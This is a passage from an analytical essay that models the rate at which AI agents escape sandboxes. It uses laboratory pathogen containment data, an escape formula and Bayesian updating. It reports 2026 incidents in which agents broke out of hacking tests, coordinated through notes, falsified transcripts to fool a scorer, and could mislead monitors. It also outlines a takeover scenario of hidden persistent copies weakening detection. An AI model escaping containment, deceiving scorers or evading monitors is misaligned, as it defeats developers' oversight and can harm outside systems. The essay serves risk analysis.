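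Canada's rate is an average over more than a thousand licences, at least 93% of which had no incident in 2024, whereas Anthropic is a single company that appears in the comparison because it had incidents. Anthropic also began measuring its models' hacking skills in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges and has added others since, so its yearly count of incidents could rise even if each run became safer. One long run may also carry more risk than many short ones, since OpenAI found that agents using a very large amount of reasoning drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

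None of the ratios in the table can therefore serve as an adjustment factor. People plausibly leave gaps in containment about as often at AI companies as at laboratories, but the other parts of the escape rate need their own estimates.

### When better stopping cancels better searching

The escape formula shows when one effect cancels the other. For a baseline, suppose 1,000 laboratories together leave 50 openings a year, a germ gets through 4% of them, and staff fail to stop half of the resulting escapes. That gives one unstopped escape a year (50 × 0.04 × 0.5). The first two figures are close to Canada's rates of exposure and infection, and the third is a guess.

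Now replace the germ with an AI agent that is ten times as likely to use an opening. The rate rises tenfold unless staff also get better at stopping escapes. To bring it back to one, they have to cut the share that goes unstopped from 50% to 5%. In general, better stopping cancels better searching only if the chance of going unstopped falls by at least the factor by which the chance of using an opening rises. When agents also make openings of their own, the condition is stricter:

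*fall in the chance of going unstopped ≥ rise in the chance of use × rise in the number of openings*

The chance that an opening is used can't exceed 100%, so from a start of 4% it can rise at most 25-fold. The number of openings has no such limit, so an agent that finds unknown flaws can raise the rate further than one that is only quick to use known ones.

In one example, agents work for a developer that reads its logs late. They add ten openings to the 50 that people leave, and they use 40% of the 60. The developer eventually catches 90% of escapes but takes 12 days on average, so about 80% do serious harm first. That leaves about 19 escapes that are not stopped in time (60 × 0.4 × 0.8), or 19 times the baseline.

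The same agents could be safer than germs if the developer had good live monitors. If the monitors catch 99% of escapes, after an hour on average, only 1% go unstopped and the rate falls to 0.24 times the baseline. Openings have risen 1.2-fold and their use tenfold, so to break even, the chance of an escape going unstopped has to fall 12-fold, from 50% to about 4%. A developer that stopped 90% of escapes in time would do far better than any did in 2026, but its rate would still be 2.4 times the baseline.

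Multiplying averages can leave out most of the risk if the agents that search best are also the hardest to stop. Suppose nine agents in ten use 1% of openings and go unstopped 10% of the time, while the tenth uses 80% of them and goes unstopped 90% of the time. The averages across agents are 8.9% and 18%, which multiply to 1.6%. The true figure is 7.3%, because the tenth agent causes nearly all the escapes. The correct calculation averages the chance of going unstopped over escapes instead of over agents.

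### Three kinds of system

An AI's goal strongly affects which side of the break-even point it falls on. The figures below are also invented, and each range runs from the value for the fast monitor to the value for the slow one in the examples above.

| What the barrier contains | Openings left + made | Share used | Share not stopped | Unstopped escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A germ | 50 + 0 | 4% | 50% | 1 |
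| A system that doesn't search | 50 + 0 | 1% | 1% to 80% | 0.005 to 0.4 |
| A task-driven agent that searches but doesn't hide | 50 + 10 | 40% | 1% to 80% | 0.24 to 19 |
| A capable agent that wants out and can mislead monitors | 50 + 50 | 90% | 90% | 81 |

The historical rate is too high for a system that doesn't search for openings. A model that tidies spreadsheets might accidentally get out through an open connection while trying to download a file, but it won't test one barrier after another. Its escape rate stays below the historical rate even if nobody reads the logs for days, because it is unlikely to use an opening.

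Whether an agent searches depends partly on how its developer sets it up. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models compromise infrastructure during the same hacking exercise. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. If a similar change cut the 40% in the table to 0.4%, even the developer that takes 12 days would have only a fifth of the baseline rate. That would be a large reduction for little effort, but OpenAI devised the test after the incident and used only one kind of task, so the effect might be much smaller on others.

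A task-driven agent could fall on either side of the break-even point, depending on how quickly somebody stops it. Most of the agents in the 2026 break-ins were task-driven. As far as METR could tell, even OpenAI's were trying to fool a scorer, not people. The developers could have caught them early but mostly didn't. The historical rate was probably too low for agents like these under the monitoring companies had in the first half of 2026.

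If an AI agent is trying to escape and can mislead its monitors, every part of the formula should be adjusted toward a higher escape rate. The most important factor is whether monitoring still works when the agent is trying to defeat it, and the record of germ containment provides no evidence about that.

Nobody has shown that such an agent exists, but even a small chance of one has a large effect on the estimate. If a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is of this kind and a 95% chance that it never searches, the expected number of escapes is about four, nearly all from the 5% case. Because copies of a model share its tendencies, the developer would probably see either almost no escapes or very many.

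### Updating a historical rate with AI data

A historical rate can still be a starting estimate, which AI data gradually replace. Statisticians often use a gamma distribution for this, a curve that describes how uncertain we are about a rate. Two numbers define it, and we can read them as an imaginary record of *k* events in *b* years. If the real record then adds *n* events in *t* years, and those events are independent, the updated estimate is:

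*(k + n) / (b + t)*

According to Tran and colleagues, Canada had 436 exposure incidents in 7,852 licence-years from 2016 to 2023. We could set *k* to 436 and *b* to 7,852 to forecast another year in the same laboratories. Using those values for AI companies would be absurd, because decades of AI incidents would hardly change the starting estimate.

The Canadian data suggest a better weight. Average rates for the seven main types of licence holder ranged from 10 incidents per 1,000 licences a year in government environmental laboratories to 165 in public health laboratories. A gamma distribution with that much spread has a weight of a little under two incidents. AI companies probably differ from laboratories more than laboratories differ from one another, so a lower weight of one incident seems fair. Keeping the Canadian rate of 55.5 per 1,000 then means setting *k* to 1 and *b* to 18.

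For the AI data, we assume that five developers ran comparable tests for the first seven months of 2026 and searched their records properly, which gives 2.9 developer-years. The calculation requires independent events, so we count causes instead of incidents. There are two causes: the open connection at the testing firm Irregular and the package service at OpenAI.

The updated estimate is (1 + 2) / (18 + 2.9), or 0.14 new causes of break-ins per developer-year. That is about one every seven developer-years, with a 95% interval from one in 34 to one in three. The estimate is two and a half times the Canadian rate, and this ratio understates the difference because the Canadian count includes many exposures that did no harm.

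The historical rate has a weight of *b* / (*b* + *t*) in this estimate, which falls to half when *t* equals *b*. How soon that happens depends on how many incidents' worth of evidence we assign to the Canadian record.

| Weight given to the Canadian record | Updated estimate per developer-year | Developer-years until AI data have half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 436 incidents | 0.056 | 7,852 |
| 10 incidents | 0.066 | 180 |
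| 1 incident | 0.14 | 18 |
| 0.1 incident | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| None | 0.69 | 0 |

With five developers, 18 developer-years take about three and a half years to accumulate, and 1.8 take about four months. A forecaster who gives the laboratories a weight of one incident will therefore rely on them until about 2029. That may be too long, because on that starting estimate the chance of seeing two or more separate causes in 2.9 developer-years was only about 2%. The AI companies may have been unlucky, but it seems more likely that the laboratory rate is too low for them.

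### Why a rate measured on today's models may not last

The updating formula assumes that the underlying rate stays the same, but for AI it changes even during training. OpenAI found that probing of infrastructure outside the task became more common during one training run for the model that led the attack. A rate measured early in that run would have been too low by the end.

Sandbox tests by Marchand and colleagues show how badly a good containment record can mislead. GPT-5 never solved the hardest tasks, and with 15 attempts the usual rule for zero counts puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 20%. Mythos Preview later had a success rate of 87%. The 20% limit was reasonable for GPT-5, but anyone who assumed it would hold for the sandbox regardless of the model would have been badly wrong within months.

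Trends across models are also a poor basis for adjusting the historical rates. In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models in its incidents had stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against concluding much from three cases. That model rarely stopped in Anthropic's later replays, which weakens even this cautious interpretation.

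Testing each new model before release may not solve the problem. Anthropic says its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that both contained mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted area. It has now added one, but the next incident may depend on some other combination of conditions that nobody has thought to test.

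One way to allow for change is to give old data less weight, for example by halving the weight of all existing data on AI escapes each time a new generation of models arrives. The total weighted exposure then never exceeds twice the exposure from one generation, however long we keep records (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). If a generation lasts six months and five developers contribute, that is at most five developer-years. At a rate of 0.14 events per developer-year, we would expect less than one event. While models keep changing this fast, AI developers may be unable to measure their rate more precisely every year, as Canada's laboratories can.

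### Is the record a lower bound?

The view that historical rates are a minimum for the risk of AI escape has gained support since the summer. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that making computers secure enough to contain AI reliably will probably take years, while AI abilities advance much faster. If so, more escapes are likely unless developers deliberately slow down.

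Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has described how it changed her mind. She had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, or one agent with several helpers. She thought the reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled accounts of the summaries agents write for themselves, and she assumed the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. She was surprised by how many agents were involved, by their willingness to risk failing their own tasks for the group, and by their work on falsifying transcripts.

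Cotra now considers the attack more than halfway from the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier to an AI takeover. The takeover she has in mind would start inside an AI company, where agents would set up a hidden, persistent group of copies, draw in newer models and gradually weaken the systems meant to detect them. In late August she thought that agents would probably be able to set up such a group by the end of February 2027. She also doubts that the next warning will be as clear, because later agents might hide from people as carefully as these ones tried to hide from a scorer.

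Her account is good evidence that well-informed people had set their starting estimates too low, because she studied AI risk for a living and all her surprises were in the same direction. But those surprises came from one incident, so they are not independent, and METR investigated this incident because it was so serious. We also can't convert "halfway" into a rate, because it has no scale. In the formula, the attack should mainly raise our estimates of how many openings agents make and how readily they use them. It is weaker evidence about whether people could stop agents that were hiding from them, since these agents weren't hiding.

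The historical rates are a lower bound for agents that search for a way out, unless their developers are very good at stopping them. They aren't a lower bound for every AI, because a system that never looks for an exit could easily escape less often than a germ. The claim that security will take years to catch up is stronger for the internet as a whole than for a sandbox, because a developer can remove a sandbox's connections in a day, as OpenAI did with its package service, if it will accept less useful tests.

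### Does the record exaggerate the danger?

Sceptics see the same attack as an ordinary engineering failure. The law professor Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI's models got out because "someone left the door open", and that awe at their abilities makes the company look impressive when it should look careless. Klonick quotes the security expert Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, goes further in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, saying that basic engineering practice could have prevented the incident entirely and that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility.

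Klonick wrote four weeks before OpenAI published its technical report. The open door describes Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's, in which agents broke through previously unknown flaws. But the sceptics are right that OpenAI's own decisions made the break-in easier.

If AI companies are ordinary firms that cut corners, as Klonick says, then other institutions' record of mistakes is a good guide to theirs. The sceptics' argument removes one reason to adjust the historical rate upwards without giving a reason to adjust it downwards. Better practice could also have prevented most laboratory accidents, yet they keep happening. Tran and colleagues found that Canada's exposure rate in 2024 did not differ statistically from the average for the previous eight years, despite compulsory reporting and an investigation after each incident. Better reporting may be hiding some improvement, but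 there is no sign of a steep fall.

A more convincing reason to think the record exaggerates the risk is that an AI developer can add a blocking monitor or a clearer instruction once and apply it to every later run. A laboratory that learns from a torn glove has to retrain its staff one at a time, and they will forget. OpenAI also describes the attack as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents to coincide. That may be true of this attack, but agents have now acted on outside systems in several other ways, so this combination can't be the only dangerous one.

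Some people instead dismiss the attack by arguing that software has no intentions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* replies that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. Whether software has intentions doesn't affect the escape formula, which includes only the chance that an agent uses an opening, whatever the cause. Intentions would matter for forecasting what an agent does once it is out.

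The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. It borrows the term "normal accident" from Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex technologies will have accidents even under flawless management. It compares AI escape to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of control and infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. The government-backed team set up in response began with four part-time workers, and a wider network of such teams took until about 2005 to build. The comparison is useful as a warning about how long people may take to get good at stopping AIs that have left a developer's own systems, but it can't give us an escape rate.

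### Should we drop the comparison?

The most radical position is that no adjustment can make the historical rate usable. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that past events help forecast the next one only to the extent that their causes are similar. An insurer can predict car accidents from earlier accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it chooses. There are no comparable past events for human extinction caused by AI, so the essay concludes that any probability given for it is a guess.

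In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) used historical comparisons to derive starting estimates of the probability that artificial general intelligence would cause extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on which comparisons he used and how he combined them. He still found the comparisons worthwhile, because they give a reason for concern that doesn't rest on speculation, and because most of them don't support odds of extinction above 50%. Defenders of forecasting add that stating a number at least makes it clear where people disagree.

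The objection is weaker here, because an escape from a sandbox is much closer to events on record than extinction is. AI agents have now escaped several times, and those escapes are a better comparison than germs for the next one of the same kind. For a task-driven agent, the laboratory rate may deserve no more than the one incident's worth of weight it has in the calculation above, and a forecaster who ignored it would lose little accuracy. The laboratory record is still useful mainly as evidence of how often careful people leave openings, which AI companies have only begun to record.

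The objection is much stronger for an agent that tries to escape, or a model running where nobody can recall it. Nobody has a record of such events, and we may not be able to tell good forecasters from bad ones. AI as Normal Technology imagines two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and one who does the same except never goes below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of ranking them correctly. A forecaster who gives a catastrophic escape a 1% chance and one who gives it a one-in-a-million chance could therefore have equally good records on everything else.
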